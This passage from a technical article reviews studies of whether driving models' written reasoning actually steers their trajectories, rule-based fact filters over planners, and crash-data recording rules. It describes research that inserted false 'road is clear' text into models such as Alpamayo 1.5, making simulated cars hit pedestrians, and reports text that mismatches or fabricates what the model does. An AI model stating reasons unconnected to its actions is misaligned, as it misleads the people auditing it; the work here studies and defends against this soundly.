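Inserting the autoencoder had itself lowered the overall score from 0.524, so the fairest measure of the gain is the rise from 0.524 to 0.593. These features affected the planner's ordinary choices, since it chose slower and more cautious trajectories without them.

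Motzkus and Bernhard selected the three features for their effect on the scores and label them only by number. The experiment changed the driving without identifying a concept, such as "cyclist", that a screen could display. It would also help to know whether zeroing three other equally active features has the same effect, because any disturbance that makes a planner more cautious might reduce both collisions and progress.

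Researchers could test a named feature by combining the methods of the two studies. They would change the light from green to red in the image but hold the supposed red-light feature at its green-light value. If the car still stopped, the planner must have been getting the information another way. If it drove on, the feature was carrying the information in that scene. Repeating the test with a different feature of similar strength held fixed would show whether the result was specific to the named feature.

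## Driving models that write down what they see

People have to guess names for the features inside an end-to-end planner. A vision-language-action model instead describes its driving in words. For example, it might write "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead" and then output a plan that slows the car. Like any other label, this text may have no effect on how the car drives.

In 2026 several groups tested whether the text these models write affects their driving, by changing the text or the images. In some tests false text had no effect, while in others it made a simulated car hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for. Results conflict even for a single model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5.

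### From images to a sentence and a trajectory

*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes Alpamayo 1.5 as an open model with 10 billion parameters that writes a short text and then plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving. The text is usually one sentence that gives a decision and a reason. The model's inputs include images from several cameras and the car's recent motion.

A language model writes the text first, one word or part of a word at a time. A second network, the trajectory decoder, then refines random numbers in steps until they form a plan. According to Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, this decoder reads the internal values that the language model has stored for both the images and the text. If I stands for the images, m for the car's recent motion, r for the text and a for the trajectory, the model works in two steps:

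r ~ p(r | I, m), then a ~ p(a | r, I, m).

The images can affect the trajectory directly or through the text, so a decoder that used only the images could still produce trajectories that matched the text.

Other models connect the two differently. The first row of the table comes from Nguyen and colleagues, and the other rows come from Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

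| Design | What the trajectory is computed from |
|---|---|
| Early systems that turned sensor data into text for a language model | the text |
| AutoVLA | images and text, in one network that writes the text and then continues with codes for short movements |
| Alpamayo | images and text, in a separate decoder |
| ORION | a single list of numbers that summarises the images and several rounds of questions and answers |
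| OmniDrive | shared image features, without the text |

Editing the text can't change the trajectory in OmniDrive, but it could in AutoVLA and Alpamayo. The architecture of those two models doesn't show whether it does. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA survey of 130 methods, warns that text can look like reasoning even when a separate planner produced the action.

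### When the image already settles the decision

Suppose planner D brakes if the images show a pedestrian or the text mentions one, while planner E uses only the images. A tester keeps the images fixed and changes the text.

| Images | Text | Planner D | Planner E |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian ahead | deleted | brakes | brakes |
| pedestrian ahead | "the road is clear" | brakes | brakes |
| empty road | "pedestrian ahead" | brakes | drives on |

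Only the third test distinguishes planner D from planner E. They look the same in the first two because the image alone is enough to make planner D brake, which makes its text redundant, while planner E always ignores its text.

A real model may also weigh conflicting evidence, and a clear view of an empty road may outweigh a sentence about a pedestrian. Even the third test could then show no effect unless the tester hides or degrades the images.

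### Contradictory text at a green light

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, ran a test of this kind on one scene, in which a car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's text with five alternatives. One described a pedestrian approaching the crosswalk, and another said the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. The other three called for acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text mattered, the five trajectories should have diverged.

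The researchers repeated the test with the images hidden, with the motion history hidden, and with both hidden. OpenREAD is another driving model.

| Inputs available besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| images and motion history | no effect | no effect |
| images only | no effect | no effect |
| motion history only | some effect | no effect |
| neither | clear effect | no effect |

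OpenREAD could use its text, but the images outweighed it, since the same sentences changed the trajectory once the images were removed. Alpamayo 1.5 appeared to ignore its text altogether. Removing the text while keeping the other inputs also left its trajectory almost unchanged. The text had no effect on two general-purpose models when the images were available. Without the images, their trajectories were meaningless, so hiding the images revealed little about their use of text.

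Chembu and colleagues describe these results qualitatively and reasonably call them an existence proof. In their appendix, they go further and conclude that current driving models produce language in parallel with the trajectory. One scene is too little evidence for that, especially one with a plainly visible green light.

Their main benchmark is much larger, but it tests how models respond to hypothetical changes. Across 1,000 cases, it adds a changed premise to the prompt, such as a light turning red, and compares the new trajectory with a reference. ORION's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 98.7 per cent of cases and Alpamayo 1.5's in 34 per cent. Alpamayo's changed meaningfully in the right direction in only 16.8 per cent. These models respond poorly to hypothetical questions, but they could still use the text they write about the actual scene.

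The benchmark also showed almost no correlation (−0.1) between how well 13 models answered causal questions and how accurately they predicted trajectories. Because this result compares different models, it can't show whether the text any one model writes affects its driving.

### Editing the text, with a paraphrase as control

Manalu and colleagues tested many more scenes and measured the changes in metres. They edited each model's own text, recomputed the trajectory, and took the average distance between the new and original trajectories. Any new wording might move a trajectory slightly, so they subtracted the change caused by a paraphrase with the same meaning:

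effect of an edit = change after the edit − change after a paraphrase.

The paraphrase is a matched control. The table gives the average effects in metres. ORION's averages come from 799 nuScenes scenes, and the others from 349 real driving events in NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. For comparison, the last row shows how far the trajectory moved when the researchers blanked the cameras.

| Edit | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
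|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Rewrite the decision to a different one | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Negate the decision | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Blank the cameras | 2.58 | 2.41 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

Deleting their text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. A test that only deleted the text would have suggested that AutoVLA depended heavily on its reasoning, when it mostly needed some plausible text.

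Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its text had no more effect than paraphrasing it, but replacing the stated decision with a different one moved the trajectory by 0.64 metres on average and its final point by about 2 metres. This is what one would expect if the text usually repeats what the decoder can get from the images. The decoder can then plan without the text, but a false sentence can still change the plan.

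Manalu and colleagues describe the coupling as weak because even the strongest edit had only 19 per cent of the effect of blanking the cameras. That is a harsh comparison, since a car with no images is in a far stranger situation than a car with one wrong sentence. The ratio also doesn't mean that the text supplies 19 per cent of the decision.

### Removing the object that the text names

The same researchers also edited the images instead. They found the object that a model's text gave as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view, along with its shadows and reflections. The model then wrote new text and planned again. They prepared 157 such objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

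In the new text, the models never described the missing object as still present, which is good evidence that their statements about objects depend on the images. The trajectories did not always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck on the left. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory barely changed.

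Even if the text and the trajectory had changed together, the test could not have shown that the text caused the new trajectory, because the decoder also received the images with the truck erased. The test lacked a run that erased the truck but kept the original sentence about it. If the trajectory still changed as it did with the new text, the images alone would be enough to explain the change.

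### One sentence, many trajectories

In *Say the Same, Act Differently*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the camera images can turn a safe Alpamayo plan into one that leads to a collision, without changing a word of the sentence the model writes.

The problem also occurs with ordinary images, in a milder form. Across 1,181 recorded clips, Alpamayo wrote only 258 different texts. The most common, about keeping distance to the vehicle ahead, appeared in 245 clips, in which the distance the model planned to travel over 6.4 seconds ranged from 10 to 208 metres. For 37 per cent of all clips, another clip had the same text but the opposite outcome, so that one plan came to a stop and the other did not.

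Feng and colleagues also had a language model read only the text and predict whether the planned trajectory would come to a stop. The model was right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent for always answering "no", so the text is informative but far from complete.

This means that the trajectory can change even when the sentence stays the same, but it doesn't show that the decoder ignores the text. "Keep distance" could influence the plan while the images supply the speed and the gap.

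### False text that made a simulated car crash

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber provide the strongest evidence that text can control how a car drives. They replaced the text in Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION in CARLA, a driving simulator, and recomputed the stored internal values after each replacement. As a check, they reinserted each model's own text by the same method, and the plans did not change.

On an empty city road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to travel over two seconds by 0.35 metres, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text telling the model to accelerate lengthened the distance by 0.08 metres. The effects built up when a simulated car followed the plans. After 5.9 seconds of repeated text about a car that wasn't there, the simulated car had travelled 20 metres less than it otherwise would have.

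The researchers then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying that the road was clear. Without the false text, the car always stopped.

| Obstacle | Result with "road is clear" text |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian near the kerb | hit in 4 of 4 trials |
| Pedestrian in the middle of the lane | hit in 3 of 4 trials |
| Stopped car filling the lane | stopped every time |

The text mattered most when the obstacle was hard to see, so a test with only the stopped car would have missed its effect.

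ORION's text also changed its plans, but not through its meaning. Text from a moment when ORION had braked shortened the distance it planned to travel in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated many times shortened it by 0.85 metres. A tester who tried only the original text would have wrongly concluded that ORION was acting on the text's meaning.

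These experiments probably exaggerate the text's influence on Alpamayo. NVIDIA trained the model on real roads, so CARLA's images are unfamiliar to it, and the decoder may have relied more on the text than it normally would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore call their effect sizes upper bounds. The unfamiliar images could also explain why Manalu and colleagues found a smaller effect on real recordings.

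It doesn't explain why Chembu and colleagues found no effect from the text, since hiding the images should have made the text more influential. Their inserted text may never have reached Alpamayo's decoder. The decoder reads stored internal values, so changing the visible words without recomputing those values would not affect it. Running both groups' software on the same scene with the same sentences would settle this. Until then, Alpamayo 1.5 probably does use its text to some extent, because two sets of controlled experiments outweigh a test on one scene.

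### Agreement is not causation

Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often each model's text agreed with its planned change of speed. ORION's text agreed 74 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the scene and the distance. Agreement was often much lower for Alpamayo 1.5, falling to 47 per cent close to crossing pedestrians. ORION's plans responded just as strongly to scrambled words, yet someone using agreement to choose the model with the more trustworthy text would have picked ORION.

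ORION's text and trajectory agree because both come from the same images. Some of the disagreement between Alpamayo's text and its driving came from timing, since the text still called for slowing down after the car had already slowed to a crawl.

AutoVLA shows a similar pattern. When its text on the nuScenes scenes specified left or right, the trajectory ended on that side in 187 of 202 cases, although edits to the text's meaning had little effect. On the real driving events, Alpamayo 1.5's trajectory ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 cases. But this measure is unreliable on bends, because it is relative to the car's original heading, not its lane. In an example from Yu and colleagues, Alpamayo wrote that it would nudge left around a trash bin, and its trajectory ended 6.6 metres to the right of the original heading. The road curved right, and within its lane the car had moved from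 0.96 metres right of centre to 0.54 metres left, as the text described.

Yu and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Priyadershi and Frtunikj, who disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that the trajectory moved 5.3 times as far when the text also changed as when it did not. This is a strong association, but a large disturbance would probably change both the text and the trajectory.

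*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) sets a stricter standard than causal use. In a fully faithful model, the images would affect the trajectory only through the text, so overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" would always produce a right turn. Such a model's text and trajectory must agree, but agreement doesn't prove that a model is fully faithful, because it can write text that matches a trajectory it computes some other way.

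What a model writes can influence its driving even when the two don't match. For example, a model may write "stop", and that word may slow the car slightly without making it stop.

### Training the text to be faithful

Some of the mismatch may come from the training examples. Developers often show a language model what the car did next in a recorded drive, then have it write the reasoning for that action. *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) reports that, compared with explanations written from the scene alone, people rated these explanations as less faithful and found more serious fabrications in them. It proposes having the model reason from the scene first and only then fit a trajectory.

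Another approach is to reward agreement during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a score for each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues report that NVIDIA trained Alpamayo 1.5 this way. They found that inserted text affected its plans three to five times as much as it affected Alpamayo-R1's. Manalu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo 1.5 responded more consistently to changes in meaning. The reward may explain these differences, but Nguyen and colleagues say Alpamayo 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data.

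Foutter and colleagues reward more than the final match. Their model writes a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre, and then plans a trajectory. A separate critic, called Pinocchio, judges five links:

- images and description
- description and justification
- justification and manoeuvre
- manoeuvre and trajectory
- justification and trajectory

They trained the critic on judgements by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the majority of human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the link. They then trained the driving model on about 100,000 scenes, rewarding it for both accurate trajectories and consistent links.

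On about 20,000 German scenes, all five links were consistent in 61 per cent of the trained model's outputs, compared with 43 per cent for a model rewarded only for accurate trajectories and 57.5 per cent for one rewarded for reasoning like the expert examples. The trained model was slightly less accurate than the accuracy-only model, with an average trajectory error of 4.32 metres rather than 4.17. Gemini judged both the critic's training examples and the final results, so the scores may favour a model trained to match Gemini's judgements.

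The researchers also inserted hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 images. Their model responded appropriately in both text and trajectory to about five of the images (7.6 per cent), compared with about three (4.6 per cent) for Alpamayo 1.5. They present this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two images, and both models failed on more than 90 per cent of the images.

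Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could satisfy the critic without using its text to plan. It could instead learn to describe its trajectory better. Editing the model's text both before and after this training would show whether the text's causal effect on the trajectory had grown along with the agreement between the two.

If text influences the decoder strongly enough to stop a car for a real pedestrian whom the decoder would have missed, wrong text can also send the car towards a pedestrian, as in the simulated crashes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest detecting false statements before they reach the decoder, or limiting how far text can influence safety-critical decisions.

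### Checking the trajectory against the text

Yu and colleagues check each plan before the car follows it, without changing the model. They had people judge 150 pairs of text and trajectory that Alpamayo 1.5 produced while driving in simulated scenes rebuilt from real recordings. Fifty of the texts were unreliable, usually because they made claims that the images didn't support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was in the next lane. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 didn't match the trajectory.

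Trajectories that did not match the text were unsafe more often (seven of 26) than those that did (two of 74). The researchers then gave language models the text and the planned positions and asked whether the two agreed. Every model did better when also given the car's position relative to its lane. The best version caught 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. It was less precise at detecting unsafe trajectories, flagging seven of the nine unsafe ones but also 18 of the 91 safe ones.

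This kind of check works whether or not the text caused the trajectory. Even if the model derives each separately from the same images, a disagreement between them suggests that one is wrong.

But people had removed the unreliable texts before this test, and nobody could do that in a moving car. If Alpamayo wrote that the lane was clear and then planned to drive into a pedestrian it had missed, the text and the trajectory would agree, so the check would pass. Training a model to make its trajectory follow its text could make such cases more common, because more of its false statements would be matched by its trajectory.

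## Making a planner obey stated facts

Developers can have a language model state only facts about the scene and use fixed rules to apply those facts to a separate planner, instead of checking a driving model's text after it has planned. Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues tested this design against several controls in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026). With their rules, every change to the car's path had a checkable reason, and the driving score rose. But the experiment could not establish that the content of the facts caused the rise.

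Vitelli, Chang and colleagues (2021) had already put rules over a learned planner in *SafetyNet*, which they ran on a real car in San Francisco. When the planned trajectory failed a check, the software replaced it with the most similar trajectory that passed. In simulation this cut collisions by 95 per cent, though the car was too passive about 30 per cent more often. Those rules relied on the car's ordinary perception system, whereas the rules in Jain and colleagues' experiment rely on facts written by a language model.

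### The fact sheet and the five rules

The planner is Drive-JEPA (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). It proposes candidate paths, scores them and follows the one with the highest score. Jain and colleagues used 32 candidates, each covering the next four seconds, and froze the planner's learned weights.

They fine-tuned an NVIDIA language model, Cosmos-Reason2-8B, to write a fact sheet from three front cameras and the car's recent motion. The sheet gives:

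- the traffic light and the distance to its stop line
- the gap to the vehicle ahead
- the free width on each side of the route
- the adjacent lanes, and which of them are oncoming
- the positions and speeds of other road users
- the free distance, which is how far the car can go before the first required stop

A fixed program then works out where each candidate path would take the car and applies five rules:

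1. No corner of the car goes more than 0.5 metres outside the stated free width.
2. The car stays at least 0.5 metres from every stated road user, assuming that each keeps its stated velocity.
3. The car never enters a lane that the sheet gives as oncoming.
4. The car does not cross the stop line if the sheet gives the light as red.
5. The front bumper goes no more than 3 metres beyond the stated free distance.

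The filter removes every path that breaks a rule. Write F for the fact sheet, S(F) for the paths that survive and sₖ for the planner's own score for path k. The car then drives

k* = the path k in S(F) with the highest sₖ.

The filter adds no preferences of its own. If no path survives, the car drives the planner's original choice.

### One frame at a red light

In this invented frame, the car is travelling at 10 m/s. The sheet gives a red light with its stop line 20 metres ahead, and a free distance of 20 metres. Three of the candidates are:

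| Path | Planner's score | Distance covered in 4 s | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep going | 0.91 | 40 m | 4 and 5 |
| B: stop just before the line | 0.84 | 18 m | none |
| C: stop early | 0.60 | 12 m | none |

Without the filter, the car drives path A and runs the red light. The filter removes path A, so the car drives path B instead. A log could record the red light and the free distance as the reasons for the change.

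The light's colour and the free distance both describe the same required stop, so a tester has to change both. If the tester changes only the light to green, rule 5 still removes path A because the free distance is still 20 metres, and the light would appear to have no effect.

If the sheet lists a red light when the light is green, the car stops unnecessarily, but the log records the false reason. If the light is red and the sheet omits it, the car drives path A, and the filter logs nothing because it made no change.

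### How the test scores a path

The score is the extended predictive driver model score, or EPDMS. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a product of four checks and a weighted average:

EPDMS = collision × road area × direction × traffic light × (5P + 5T + 2L + 2H + 2E) / 16.

The first four terms are each 1 if the path, respectively, avoids at-fault collisions, stays on the drivable area, doesn't go against traffic and obeys the traffic lights. A failure makes that term 0, though some collision and direction failures make it ½. P is progress, T is time to collision, L is lane keeping, and H and E measure comfort within and between plans. The score ignores a violation if the human driver also committed it in the same scene.

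Path A runs the red light, so it scores 0 however smooth it is. If path B gets 0.6 for progress and full marks on the other measures, it scores (3 + 5 + 2 + 2 + 2)/16 = 0.875. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

Jain and colleagues' main test set, navhard, adds a second stage in which the planner must also plan from computer-generated scenes that begin near where its first path could have ended. The evaluator takes a weighted average of the scores from these scenes, giving the most weight to those that begin closest to where the path actually ended, and multiplies it by the first score. If path B's follow-up scenes average 0.6, its combined score is 0.525. Stopping early therefore changes both the first score and which follow-up scenes count most.

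As *CodeWAM* (2026) explains, the evaluator averages the results for two successive frames in each group of scenes, then averages across groups. Because navhard has only 225 groups, differences of a point or two are hard to distinguish from chance.

The score is a reasonable stand-in for simulated driving. Cao and colleagues compared 83 planners and found that a reduced version of it, without the traffic-light check, accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop scores. But it may overrate cautious planners. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared eight planners using an earlier version of the score. The planner with the best safety scores ranked third on that version but fifth in closed-loop driving, and they attribute the difference to penalties for slow driving. The score could also overrate a filter that often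 stops the car.

### Three comparisons

Jain and colleagues compared the filter with three alternatives:

- **No facts:** the frozen planner drives its own first choice.
- **Shuffled facts:** the filter works as usual but receives a fact sheet from another scene.
- **Matched control:** in every frame where the filter changed the path, the car drives the planner's next-best path, without consulting any fact.

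They also ran the filter with exact facts, which came from the map and the dataset's annotations of road users rather than from the language model. A car on the road would not have these facts, so this run only indicates what better facts might achieve. Brackets in the table give 95 per cent intervals.

| Filter's gain over | Language model's facts (score 43.6) | Exact facts (score 45.6) |
|---|---|---|
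| no facts (score 41.2) | 2.4 [0.1 to 4.7] | 4.4 [2.4 to 6.4] |
| shuffled facts | 3.5 [1.0 to 5.9] | 4.4 [2.4 to 6.5] |
| matched control | 2.0 [−0.1 to 4.2] | 3.6 [1.7 to 5.6] |

Any change to a planner that often chooses badly might produce the gain over no facts. Jain and colleagues had left out an original Drive-JEPA step that favours paths consistent with the previous plan, because the step applies one of the benchmark's own comfort checks. Restoring it raised the score to 43.5 without using any facts about the scene, almost as large a gain as the filter produced.

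The larger margin, 3.5 points over shuffled facts, also overstates how much correct facts help. Shuffled facts score about 40.1, below the planner's own 41.2, so roughly a third of the margin comes from the harm done by wrong facts. The comparison does show that the filter responds to what the sheet contains.

The matched control is the most demanding of the three, partly because it changes only the frames that the filter picked out. It therefore shares any benefit of using the facts to detect when the planner's first choice is dangerous. In the red-light frame, the planner's next-best path is B, so the filter and the control both choose B. The margin between them comes entirely from frames where the facts lead to a different replacement.

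With the language model's facts, that margin is 2.0 points and its interval just includes zero. Jain and colleagues are right not to conclude that the facts raised the score, though the result leans towards the facts helping. If a test with twice as many groups gave the same margin, the interval would run from roughly 0.5 to 3.5. With exact facts, the margin is clearly above zero, so correct facts can improve this planner's choices.

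A weak control can make a result look much stronger than it is. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) reports that erasing a pattern linked to a cue in a small language model had a substantial effect, larger than that of erasing a random pattern. But erasing a pattern derived in the same way from shuffled labels produced most of the same effect.

Tests of rule layers often compare a car's driving only with and without the rules. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) did this in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, with five rules placed between a frozen driving model and the car's controls. In unfamiliar simulated scenes, the share of routes that the car completed cleanly rose from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent with the rules, but the share with an infraction for driving too slowly also rose, from 72 to 92 per cent. Some of the benefit may therefore have come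 from slowing down more often, regardless of what the rules detected. A control that braked equally often without using information about the scene would help separate the effect of slowing down from the effect of the rules' detections.

### Giving the same facts to a learned component

Jain and colleagues also gave the fact sheet to two learned components. The first was a re-ranker, trained on simulator outcomes, that chose among the planner's 32 paths based on the sheet and how far each path complied with it. The second was a retrained version of the planner's final layers, with the facts as an extra input.

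| Component | Score without facts | Score with facts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranker | 36.7 | 35.5 | −1.1 [−2.9 to 0.6] |
| Retrained final layers | 40.8 | 39.4 | −1.4 [−3.4 to 0.6] |

Removing the facts changed the re-ranker's choice in more than a third of frames, so it was clearly using them. But using them did not detectably improve the paths it chose, and its chosen path complied with the whole sheet of facts in only about half of the frames.

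Jain and colleagues acknowledge that these are weak examples of learned components, because all four versions score below the unmodified planner. The final layers were also trained on exact facts but tested on the language model's imperfect ones. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), free-form written reasoning likewise brought no discernible benefit to planning, but other learned planners have benefited from scene information.

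Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners to detect traffic lights and signs and to use those detections when planning. One planner's navhard score rose from 25.1 to 28.9, and another's from 48.3 to 51.8. When the first planner learned only the locations of the lights and signs, not their meanings, it reached just 26.2, so most of its gain came from the meanings. This is good evidence that a learned planner can benefit from such labels, but the scores don't show which sign changed which path.

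Some designs combine the two approaches. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) describes a system that uses explicit rules to determine which risks apply to the scene, then passes those risks to a language model and a learned planner. On a different test, this system scored 1.30 points higher than one given safety rules that were merely on a related topic. The explicit rules make the risks easy to check, but how the planner uses them still needs testing.

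### Right, used and helpful

Jain and colleagues asked separately whether each fact was right, whether it changed the driving, and whether that change helped. The answers for a single fact often differed.

On held-out real scenes, the stated free distance was within 2 metres of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The language model detected 86 per cent of vehicles ahead but only 65 per cent of red lights. In a fifth of the scenes that required a stop, its output described the way as clear.

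The filter used the facts to change the planner's choice of path in 1,221 of the 5,912 navhard frames, about 21 per cent. In the other frames, the planner's first choice already complied with the sheet, or no path did. For example, a correct "red light" on the sheet would have had no effect if the planner had already chosen a path that stopped.

The simulator confirmed the stated fact in only 40 per cent of the changes. A change counted as confirmed if the path the filter removed failed the simulator's test for that kind of fact, for example by running a red light. The stated facts in the other 60 per cent were not all false. The sheet might correctly place a cyclist near the car's path, for example, but the cyclist might then turn away, making the removed path safe. Still, many of the logged reasons would not have justified the change.

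More accurate facts didn't increase the gain either. Jain and colleagues trained the language model further on its two most frequent errors, red lights near a stop line and slow vehicles 20 to 40 metres ahead. Its facts about lights, stop lines and distant vehicles improved, but the filter's gain fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. The intervals are wide enough that the fall may be chance. The facts may also have improved on average but not in the few decisive frames.

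A second experiment suggests another reason why a stated fact can help without being right. Jain and colleagues built a stronger system by adding a learned path scorer and a component that keeps successive plans consistent. Neither used the stated facts, and together they raised the navhard score from 41.2 to 51.8. They then applied only the free-distance rule, this time shortening the chosen path instead of removing it. This added 0.3 points to the navhard score, which is within the noise, and lowered the score on navtest, a set of mostly easier real scenes, from 90.2 to 88.2.

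In the 344 navtest scenes where the original planner had failed a safety check, shortening the path raised the score by 3.7 points. Shuffled facts raised it about as much, so the car seems to have benefited mainly from stopping sooner, whether or not the stated distance was correct. In the other scenes, the rule lowered the score by 2.1 points because it shortened paths that were already safe.

On the hardest navhard groups, the planner scored 9.4 points higher with exact distances than with shuffled ones. The size of this benefit is very uncertain, since there were only 29 such groups and the interval runs from 2.1 to 18.3 points.

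### What an auditor gets

Each time the filter removes a path, it can record the path, the rule that the path broke and the stated fact behind the removal. An auditor can compare that fact with the camera images or the map. If the fact is false, the auditor knows which error to investigate. The re-ranker's scores combine all the facts, so an auditor can't trace a change to one of them.

This is useful evidence for a safety case, the structured argument a company makes that its vehicle is safe enough. But the log covers only the filter's changes, so the evidence has several gaps.

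When the language model misses a fact, the filter changes nothing and records nothing. This is a serious weakness because the model misses about a third of red lights in real scenes. An auditor could confirm the reason for every recorded change and still know nothing about the lights the model missed. Finding those requires checking frames in which the filter did nothing.

The sheet can also lack an entry for a hazard that is plainly visible. It would probably have listed the school bus in Austin as a road user with a position and a speed. None of the five rules makes a bus's extended stop arms a reason to stop, so the filter could have let the car pass the bus at a safe distance.

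Even a correct fact has no effect when all 32 paths break a rule, because the car then drives the planner's original choice. If every path ran the red light, the car would too. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' rules act directly on the brakes, so they can stop the car even when no path is acceptable. The fact filter's log should separately record the frames in which every path broke a rule, or an investigator may assume that an unchanged path complied.

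A planner that must obey stated facts also obeys false ones. If perception reports a red light that isn't there, the planner rules out a safe path and can stop the car in moving traffic. The log doesn't prevent the stop, but it makes the error easy to find afterwards.

Jain and colleagues tested one planner, one family of language models and one benchmark, and did not test the system on a road. They wrote the fact sheets offline, so the results don't show whether a car could produce them quickly enough while driving. The language model was least reliable in unusual scenes. Its estimate of free distance was within 2 metres of the true value only about half the time in the rarest types of navhard scene, compared with nine times in ten in common ones.

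## How an investigator can test a label after a crash

Suppose a car hits a cyclist, and its log shows the label "unknown" where the camera footage plainly shows a person on a bicycle. An investigator can test whether the wrong label affected the car's driving by replaying the drive with the label corrected. The replay requires the original sensor data, the exact software the car was running and a simulator that can run them together, but current rules on crash data secure only part of this.

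### What the rules make companies record

The UN adopted rules on automated driving in June 2026. UN News (2026) reports that vehicles must have a data storage system that records safety-relevant data and makes it available for oversight. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the guidance for this system calls for recording time-stamped events, such as someone switching automated driving on or off, and fallback responses. After a trigger such as a collision, the system must also keep a continuous series of data, including the vehicle's motion and sensor information.

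The group drafting the recording rules agreed on definitions of "detected objects" in February 2026, so the records will probably include some output from the perception software. But a list of detected objects doesn't show which of them reached the planner. GlobalAutoRegs' summaries don't mention planner inputs or a neural network's internal values, so an investigator shouldn't count on finding them.

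The group also agreed to make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Those images would have covered the whole time Uber's software was detecting Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. In the Cruise crash, if the impact was the trigger, the images would have ended 1.8 seconds before the car finally stopped.

Some crashes may not set off the recording. OICA and CLEPA's *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper from two industry associations, warns that several triggers used in lorries are unreliable signs of a crash. A sudden-deceleration trigger, for example, is too sensitive for data that must be kept for months.

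Cars may also carry an event data recorder, a simpler device that stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The UN rules for these recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the date, time and location of the event. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) describes a 2026 proposal to add interventions by advanced emergency braking to the recorded data, a stage of work that the drafting group has scheduled for March 2027. This addition would help an investigator tell a backup layer's braking from the planner's. The group has already chosen a sampling rate of 10 times a second over the rate of 2 that industry backed. At 2 samples a second, a recorder would miss most label changes as fast as those in Tempe.

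The main US rule, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires companies to report certain crashes but doesn't require cars to record anything. Companies have five days to report a crash if automated driving was on in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist being struck, set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow. The report includes the version of the automation feature, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, what data is available, and a written account. A company can ask NHTSA to keep the version, the operating conditions and parts of the account confidential. The order's text doesn't list a field for object labels, planner inputs, internal values or backup braking, though a company could describe them in its account.

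NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep the order as it was. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), it declines requests to add near misses and detailed traffic-signal timing. It estimates that a report takes about two hours to prepare and describes the order as an early-warning system, with follow-up questions about crashes that warrant them. This approach is reasonable, but it means the data needed to test a label will survive only if the company keeps it until someone asks.

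The new UN rules will not automatically fill this gap in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), participating countries are expected to start bringing such a regulation into national law, but can decline if they explain why in writing.

### Before changing anything

The investigator first needs the software the car was running when it crashed. In Tempe, the NTSB identified it as version 2018.071.3p1. The investigator also needs the same map, settings and learned weights, since any of these could change how the car responds to a label.

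The investigator next has to put the label, the plan and the movement of the brakes on a single timeline. If the event recorder stores no date or time, the investigator may be able to match it to the driving log by a jolt at impact or a rise in brake pressure that appears in both.

Small timing errors can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose a log shows the label "cyclist" 1.50 seconds before impact and a brake command at 1.42 seconds. If the label's timestamp records when the camera took the picture, and classification takes 0.12 seconds, the label was not ready until 1.38 seconds before impact. The planner had already sent the brake command by then, so the label could not have caused it.

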